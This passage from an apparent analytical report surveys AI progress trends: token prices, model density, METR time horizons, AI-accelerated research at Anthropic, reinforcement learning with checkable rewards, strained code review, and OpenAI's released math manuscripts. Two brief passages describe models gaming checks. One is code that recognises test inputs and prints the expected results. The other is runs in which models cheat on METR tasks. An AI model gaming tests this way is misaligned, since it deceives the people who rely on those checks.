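When Farmer and Lafond made over 6,000 forecasts of past costs, the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple model implies, because years of fast improvement tended to follow one another. They also left out 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the costs had not clearly fallen. The formula therefore applies to technologies that are already improving. Data on production would not have helped much. Lafond and colleagues found that when extrapolation over time went badly wrong, Wright's law, which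 predicts costs from cumulative production, usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

The error in Kryder and Kim's disk forecast now looks less surprising. Disk prices in the data fell by 44% a year over 20 years, with $K$ at 0.32. With the variance doubled, a typical error for a forecast 11 years ahead is a factor of six or seven. Kryder and Kim's price per terabyte for 2020 was too low by a factor of at least six, which is about one typical error. Their forecast of a $40 drive should have included a range of roughly $6 to $260.

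### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price of language models has fallen so fast that several researchers have compared it with Moore's law. One way to measure the fall is to track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the fall varied by task. The rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) put the fall at five- to tenfold a year for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold a year and called it faster than that of any other transformative technology.

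In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied prices across the whole market instead of only the cheapest model. Statistical agencies often track the price of the same product from month to month. Zhu found that, by this method, prices fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Official US price statistics for processors once understated progress for the same reason.

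To correct for this, Zhu estimated a capability $\theta$ for each model from its test scores and fitted

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t$$

where $p$ is the list price per token and $\delta_t$ is an effect for each month. Changes in $\delta_t$ show how the price of a given capability moved. The logarithm of the average price rose by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale improved by an amount worth 0.58, so the price at constant capability fell by 0.51, or about 40% a year. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59%.

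Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, divided models by price and estimated that prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models, 1.55 years for mid-priced ones and 3.59 years for the most expensive. Du compares these halving times with the two years of Moore's law and concludes that the cheaper tiers beat it. But Moore's law counts transistors, and their price fell faster than a two-year halving implies. With prices on both sides, the comparison looks different:

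| Series | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels (Farmer and Lafond) | 10% | 6.9 years |
| DRAM (Farmer and Lafond) | 36% | 1.5 years |
| Transistors (Farmer and Lafond) | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Hard disks (Farmer and Lafond) | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Mid-priced models, per token (Du) | 36% | 1.55 years |
| Cheap models, per token (Du) | 47% | 1.1 years |
| Constant capability, per token (Zhu) | 40% | 1.4 years |
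| Cheapest model at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80–90% | 4–5 months |
| Cheapest way to complete a task (Epoch AI) | 92% | 3 months |

By Zhu's measure, language model prices fell at almost exactly the same rate as transistor prices did in the decades when those fell fastest, and the measures that follow the cheapest model show a decline several times faster.

Du's tiers deserve the least weight. A model that becomes cheap enough moves into a lower tier, so the tiers cannot be used to track a falling price. The curve for mid-priced models starts at about $61 per million tokens, although Du defines that tier as costing at most $5. The curves also fit the data poorly, and the one for the most expensive models explains only 3% of the variation.

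Zhu and the threshold studies disagree partly because they cover different years. Prices fell very fast in 2023 and 2024, while most of the decline Zhu measured came in 2025. Du dates a turning point to May 2024, when OpenAI offered GPT-4's performance for a sixth of the price and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. Such competition lowers prices by cutting profit margins, which cannot shrink indefinitely. Even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest models above a capability threshold, the price fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold.

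Prices also fell in steps. Half of the total decline Zhu found came in two months when new models were released, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026. At the average pace, they would have fallen by about 0.30 on the log scale over those seven months, which is outside Zhu's interval. But the record contains so few steps that this flat period may only be a gap between releases.

Leaked test questions may exaggerate all the estimates that rely on public tests. If a cheap new model has seen the questions in training, it can match an older model's score without matching its ability. Zhu checked nine of the tests that link old and new models and found signs consistent with leaked questions in six. Leaving out those six reduced the estimated decline from 40% to 29% a year, and the interval then included zero.

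Farmer and Lafond's results suggest caution about extending any of these series. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with $K$ close to 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly fall in log cost. If that relation held for a price falling tenfold a year, a forecast three years ahead from three years of data would have a typical error of about 75-fold. The expected fall would be a thousandfold, but the price might fall 13-fold or 77,000-fold. The relation may not hold for such a rapid decline, since the fastest-improving technology in their data, DNA sequencing, became cheaper by 57% a year. Even so, the record doesn't justify a narrow forecast range for such a short, steep series.

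### The cost of a finished task

The cost of a finished task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Agents use many tokens because, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), they repeatedly feed the same accumulated text into the model. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps and rereads everything so far each time, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens, although the full record is only 100,000 tokens long. Providers charge less for repeated text, but agents still cost far more than chat. Agents' token use also varied widely between tasks and between runs of the same task, and using more tokens did not reliably make success more likely.

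Zhu therefore also estimated a price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. These data do not establish that the price per task fell at constant capability. The result is weak and does not refute Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, which also accounts for the cost of completing tasks. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in mid-2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. The sample also included only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI's researchers identified as the cheapest at some level of performance.

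The best models have not become cheap in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on difficult tests required more expensive models, so scores alone misrepresent how much capability a dollar buys. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, while the most expensive model in Du's survey, OpenAI's o1-pro, cost $150 in March 2026. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports the cost of running several models as agents that answer questions about data, at October 2026 prices. One task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents it cost with the Chinese model GLM.

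Computer prices followed a similar pattern, in that a new top-end computer could cost as much as the last one while an older level of performance became almost free. But for most of the history of chips, the buyer of the best machine also got more computing per dollar. A buyer of the best language model may get less per dollar than a buyer of last year's level of performance, and has to decide whether the extra ability is worth the price.

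### More capability from smaller models

Language models have also become smaller for a given ability, which somewhat resembles fitting more transistors onto a chip. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference family of models would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 30-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. They found that the highest density among openly available models doubled about every three and a half months.

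Comparing two models gives a similar rate. In 2022, Google's PaLM needed 540 billion parameters to answer more than 60% of the exam questions in a set covering 57 subjects. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did so with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer, so the number of parameters needed halved about every 3.4 months.

However, size is only one measure of the resources a model requires. Phi-3-mini has 142 times fewer parameters than PaLM but used only about 34 times less training compute, because Microsoft trained it on about 3.3 trillion tokens, while Google trained PaLM on 0.78 trillion. Overtraining a small model raises its density without an equal gain in training efficiency. Part of Phi-3-mini's training text also came from other language models, so its developers relied on earlier, larger models that aren't included in its parameter count.

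Higher density saves money each time someone uses the model, and smaller models can run on cheaper hardware, including phones. But density is much harder to measure than transistors per square millimetre because it is calculated from test scores. These carry the same risk of leaked questions, and a small model that matches a large one on a test may still store fewer rare facts.

### Time horizons and Epoch AI's index

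METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time skilled people take. It fits a curve to the model's chance of success at each length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. This horizon has risen from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia. That is about 15 doublings in a little over seven years, or one every six months. Growth has been faster since 2024, with a doubling time that METR put at 89 days in January 2026.

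The time horizon is easier to interpret than most test scores because its unit is time, so doubling it has a clear meaning. But it depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If both horizons doubled every 89 days, models would reach a given task length at 80% success about ten months after reaching it at 50%. Charts of hardware performance never had to specify a success rate, because a processor that gave the right result only half the time would be useless.

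METR's tasks have also become too easy for the best models. Few of the tasks take more than several hours, and The Decoder notes that the result for Claude Opus 4.5 was based on 14 samples. The result also depends on how METR counts runs in which a model cheats. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Since the best models are near that limit, nobody can tell from this series whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026.

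Longer horizons would mean less if developers achieved them only by spending more on each task. Redwood Research tested this by measuring an affordable horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a cost limit. The limits ranged from 1/4 to 1/32 of what a person would cost. The affordable horizon still doubled about every three months, so rising costs do not explain most of the growth.

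Epoch AI's index combines many tests, so it can continue when models become too capable for any one of them to measure. Its method resembles Zhu's. A model's chance of a high score depends on the difference between its ability and the difficulty of the test, and Epoch AI estimates both at once. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, increasing by about 14 points a year towards the end of that period. In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model for the index, which should give better estimates of the index's uncertainty.

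A steady gain of 14 index points a year does not show that models improved at a steady rate, because a point has no meaning outside the index. The distance between two scores depends on which tests the index includes. When Zhu removed the six suspect tests from a similar scale, the order of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998). But the distances between them did change, and under one of Zhu's methods the estimated rate of price decline fell by more than half as a result. Such an index is good evidence of which of two models is better, but much weaker evidence of the size of the difference.

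High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index.

### Whether scaling needs repeated doublings of efficiency

The trends so far describe results over time. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, tries to derive such a trend from a scaling law. Suppose loss falls as compute to the power $-\kappa$, the developer's power supply stays constant, and the computation obtained from each unit of energy doubles $\gamma$ times a year. Adding up the compute over $t$ years gives a loss, relative to that after the initial year's worth of compute, of

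$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t} - 1}{\gamma \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses an exponent of 0.048, so each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.3% (a factor of $2^{-0.048}$), and a 10% cut takes a little over three doublings. Without efficiency gains, compute accumulates only at a constant rate, and progress soon becomes extremely slow. Lu concludes that developers need an equivalent of Moore's law, an expectation of regular efficiency gains that they can organise investment around.

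In Lu's 2025 example, reducing a model's loss from 1.0 to 0.68 nats requires about 3,000 times the compute. This takes 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years, but about six if it doubles twice a year. However, both losses are below the floors of 1.7 to 1.8 nats that other researchers estimated for ordinary text. Losses on different text and with different tokens are not strictly comparable, but a formula without a floor can predict impossible improvements.

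The 2026 version corrects this by applying the law only to the loss above the floor. Its chart uses an exponent of 0.063, so each doubling removes 4.3% of that loss. Lu also gives the formula that connects this exponent to the 2022 law, $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula gives an exponent of 0.178. Returns still diminish with this exponent, but each doubling removes 11.6% of the loss above the floor, nearly three times the share in Lu's chart.

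The comparison with Moore's law is also weaker than it looks. In the 2025 chart, the curve for Moore's law uses an exponent of 0.4, so each doubling would cut something by 24%. Lu calls the curve hypothetical and offers no measurement for it. Moore's law has no such exponent, because it describes how fast the number of transistors grew, not what people gained from them. Its counterpart for language models is the rate at which efficiency improves.

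Language models have improved faster than computer chips did under Moore's law, which describes one doubling every two years. Epoch AI estimates yearly gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from chips, which multiply to about fourfold, or two doublings a year. Lu cites other rates, from 0.75 doublings a year for image-recognition algorithms to 4.1 halvings a year in the price of GPT-3.5's performance. That fall in price reflects shrinking profit margins as well as greater efficiency. Counting operations also misses some improvements in hardware. Epoch AI found that the arithmetic capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

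Whether scaling requires these efficiency gains depends on the budget. Spending on training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, which adds 1.8 doublings of compute a year, nearly as many as efficiency does. Lu's formula assumes a constant power supply, which has not been true so far. If spending stops growing, developers will lose almost half of their yearly doublings and depend on efficiency for the rest.

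### Language models that help to build their successors

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and the design tools described earlier were a large part of how chip makers kept up with Moore's law. But people still had to supply the ideas, and the number of people needed kept growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips had come to take 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Language models can write the programs researchers use to build the next model, and can to some extent run the experiments. If they can supply a growing share of the research effort, progress might continue or speed up even as each step becomes harder.

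Developers have reported such effects for some time, but early evidence was poor. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and its own earlier research had shown that people judge their productivity poorly in such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

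METR then examined the question inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, when its researchers interviewed staff and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. In a report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

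METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. People still directed most of the work and used the models as assistants, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon."

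In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

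Thomas Kwa of METR applied similar reasoning to a jump in Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, they could complete only twice as many projects even if writing code took no time, so their code output could at most double. A larger increase means either that they have found ways to use extra code in place of other work or that much of the code is of little use. As one reader pointed out, a team might test more ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with the analysis.

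The speed-up is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test, raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, in one of Anthropic's own documents, to 1.9. Mowshowitz also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

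METR listed several reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. A claim that progress has doubled also depends on the distances between scores, which were the fragile part of Zhu's scale. But the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research.

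Readers cannot evaluate most of this themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

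There is less independent evidence about other companies. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a goal, not a measurement. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI research was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. It made its estimate while Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model. If compute grew more slowly, AI could still help them write code and plan experiments, but the experiments would have to wait for chips. It is unknown how much of the speed-up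 from AI would remain, because Anthropic has not yet had to work without rapidly growing compute.

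## Training and using language models where answers are hard to check

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, though more pretraining compute still helps. Developers looking for gains beyond pretraining turned to tasks whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model practises on such tasks and earns a reward for each correct answer. This training works only as well as the program that checks the answers. People who use the finished model face a similar difficulty when deciding which of its answers to trust.

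### How a program can train a model

One round of training on a mathematics problem might go as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers, reasoning at length before each. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program compares each final result with the known solution. For a programming task, it would run the model's code on a set of tests.
3. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
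4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the 16 answers. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of above-average answers becomes slightly more likely and the text of below-average answers slightly less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so training weights each correct answer by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the weights are all zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, since $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

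Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, so it can learn methods that people never wrote down. But the reward depends only on what the program tests. If the program checks only the final number, a response with the right number earns the full reward even if its reasoning is faulty. Code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results also earns the full reward if the program runs a fixed set of tests.

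Even a small rate of error in the checker matters a great deal on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 5% of the wrong ones:

| How often the model is correct | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can give most of its rewards to wrong answers on hard ones, where developers most want the model to improve.

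Whether the model can use the check itself also matters. The essay *Rethinking verifiability* contrasts a programming task that comes with tests and a competition problem that needs an answer key. A model can run the tests while it works on a new task, but it never sees the answer key, so the key helps only during training.

### Wei's claim that AI will master what is easy to check

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (July 2025), Jason Wei pointed out that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. He proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

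A Chinese blog post, NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, summarises Wei's five conditions for a task to count as easy to verify:

- There is an objectively correct answer.
- One check takes only seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the true quality of the answer.
- The check gives a graded score, so that it can rank answers.

People can sometimes make answers easier to check, for example by preparing an answer key or writing thorough tests. This is harder for other tasks, such as scientific research, where a hypothesis is easy to propose but may take years to test.

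The results so far partly support Wei. AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that letting models reason for longer brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Developers can check many answers in these fields automatically. Models improved at mathematics and programming even though the check often gives only a pass or a fail, so Wei's fifth condition seems helpful but not necessary.

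Other tasks fit Wei's claim less well. Models can write fluent prose and create photorealistic images, though no program can reliably measure the quality of either. They learned these skills by imitating enormous numbers of examples. Ease of checking matters most where there are too few good examples to imitate, or where developers want a model to do better than the examples. Conversely, anyone can check a count of the objects in a picture, yet Bengio and colleagues list counting them among the tasks at which leading systems still struggled in early 2026. This does not refute Wei, who said only that AI would solve such tasks eventually, but it shows that the claim is little help in predicting when.

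The comparison between fields is also biased. Developers worked hard on mathematics and programming because they could check the answers, and researchers build most of their tests in those fields for the same reason. If models had improved just as fast at giving advice or choosing research topics, the usual test scores would hardly show it. Wei's claim plausibly explains how this kind of training works, but nobody has measured progress on hard-to-check tasks well enough to say how far it lags.

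### How much more reinforcement learning buys

Progress on checkable tasks also depends on how much compute each improvement takes. Toby Ord worked this out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* from graphs OpenAI published for its reasoning models. One pair shows o1's scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When o1 computed 100 times as long before answering, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. In a later graph that includes o3, o1's successor, the score rose similarly, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in that compute.

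By Ord's rule, if $k$ times as much compute per answer produces a certain gain, reinforcement learning needs about $k^2$ times as much compute to produce the same gain. Earlier researchers had estimated that 100 times as much pretraining compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, produces about the same gain as 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Reinforcement learning would therefore need about $1{,}000^2$, or a million, times as much compute to match that step.

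Companies could accept such poor returns because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase hardly changes the bill:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a multiple of pretraining compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.1 | from 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| from 0.1 to 1 | from 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
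| from 1 to 10 | from 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| from 10 to 100 | from 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from the AI company xAI suggests that Grok 4 had already reached a multiple of about 1 in July 2025. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. He thought another tenfold or hundredfold increase might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability. After that, developers would have to rely mainly on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

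Ord explains the poor returns by how little a model learns from a pass or a fail. If the model's chance of success is $p$, one result carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. In an earlier essay by Ord, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the difficult tasks at the edge of a model's ability take more than a million tokens per attempt. The model then gets less than one bit per million tokens it writes, whereas in pretraining it learns something from nearly every token it reads.

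Some bits are more useful than others, though. Learning that a long proof works may help a model more than learning the next word of a thousand web pages. Developers can also reward the parts of a long task separately, which gives the model more to learn from.

The rule rests on a handful of graphs from one company, mostly for a single competition. OpenAI did not publish the amounts of compute, and better training methods could reduce them, as better algorithms did for pretraining. Models kept improving through September 2026, and Redwood Research found that task lengths kept doubling under a fixed cost limit, which counts against the idea that most gains now come from more expensive answers. But neither result settles whether the rule holds, because neither shows how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with better pretraining or better algorithms. Developers got a large gain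 by increasing an expense that was small at first but no longer is, much as Nvidia got a large gain from lower precision that it could not repeat many times.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Companies that use language models for programming have to check far more code than before. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before someone merges them into the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026:

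| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per developer rose 2.09-fold. The company also had more active developers, so its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew roughly ninefold.

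He and colleagues attributed only part of the 2.09-fold increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so even this comparison is not an experiment. The gain was about 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

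The researchers checked whether engineers had met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

This study is good evidence that review came under strain, because it measures review directly. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. But review did not stop the company from doubling its output, because managers handed much of the reviewing to software. The study cannot show how much output would have grown if people had kept reviewing nearly everything, since no comparable group did so.

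It also cannot show whether the lighter review did harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share that were merged fell by six percentage points, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. Neither measure would detect a rare fault, a security hole or code that becomes hard to maintain two years later. A high merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

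Evidence from public code is mixed on how often AI-assisted code goes unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. That gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. The review rate fell below 30% for a group they call "fleet operators", but it had been only about 50% before the new tools arrived.

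### From written code to released software

Merged code is still some way from a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because someone who seemed not to use AI in the same week might be using it privately. The effects shrank at nearly every stage between writing code and releasing a product:

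| Increase 21–30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete tools | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together these two kinds of tool raised commits by about 140% and releases by about 30%. Adding agents that work unattended brought the increase in commits to 180%. These agents cannot issue releases themselves, so Demirer and colleagues could not measure the agents' effect on releases and counted it as zero. The often-quoted contrast between 180% and 30% therefore compares the effect of all three kinds of tool on commits with the effect of only two on releases.

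The researchers explain the shrinking effects with a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If $x$ is the growth in what arrives from the previous stage and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by

$$y = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

They chose the constants to fit the results for autocomplete. With these constants, a 3.28-fold increase in lines of code gives a 1.54-fold increase in files, close to the measured 1.51. Applying the formula four more times predicts a 1.09-fold increase in releases, and the measured increase was 1.10. As $x$ grows without limit, $y$ approaches 1.59, so extra code could not raise the next stage's output by more than 59% unless people worked more or faster. Amdahl's law is the same formula with exponents of −1, which would allow at most a fourfold increase.

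Demirer and colleagues chose two constants to match five numbers, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. They call the model highly stylised and did not measure the time spent on review. Releases might also lag because developers put more changes into each one, or because much of the additional code was not worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues can therefore show that much of the gain disappeared before release, but not that review was the reason. In their study, He and colleagues can show that review was under strain, but they did not establish what the code achieved.

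The limit may also change. Agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, presumably because they help with later stages as well as writing code. If agents could test a product and prepare its release, the gap between code and releases would probably narrow.

AI has done little to speed up a further stage of app development, finding out whether anybody wants the app. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's store in April 2026, two to three times the usual monthly number before 2025. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. This does not prove that the new apps are bad, because users' attention is limited. But a developer can test within minutes whether an app runs, while learning whether anybody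 wants it takes months, and the numbers rose only for the part that is quick to check.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole result. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the ones before. Mathematicians rarely write in Lean, so someone usually has to translate their proofs into it first. Checking an untranslated proof is slow even for specialists. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

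In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to Quartz (2026), all ten came with complete Lean proofs. On 6 October it released a far larger and less thoroughly checked set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it sorted into 372 groups of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in theoretical computer science.

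About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's math manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, about half were released without full verification. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

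Errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

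These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but the true share with faults is probably higher, since people have had time to read only some of them closely. Infobae still reported three withdrawals at the end of November, which could mean that most of the work is sound or that few specialists have examined it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others judge how reliable it is.

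The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's public products. Mathematicians usually need months or years to accept a major result. If one specialist needed a month to check each result without a Lean proof, checking them all would take about 18 years of that person's work.

Poor writing slows this down. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Others were enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard University, who said the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics.

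### What a proof checker leaves out

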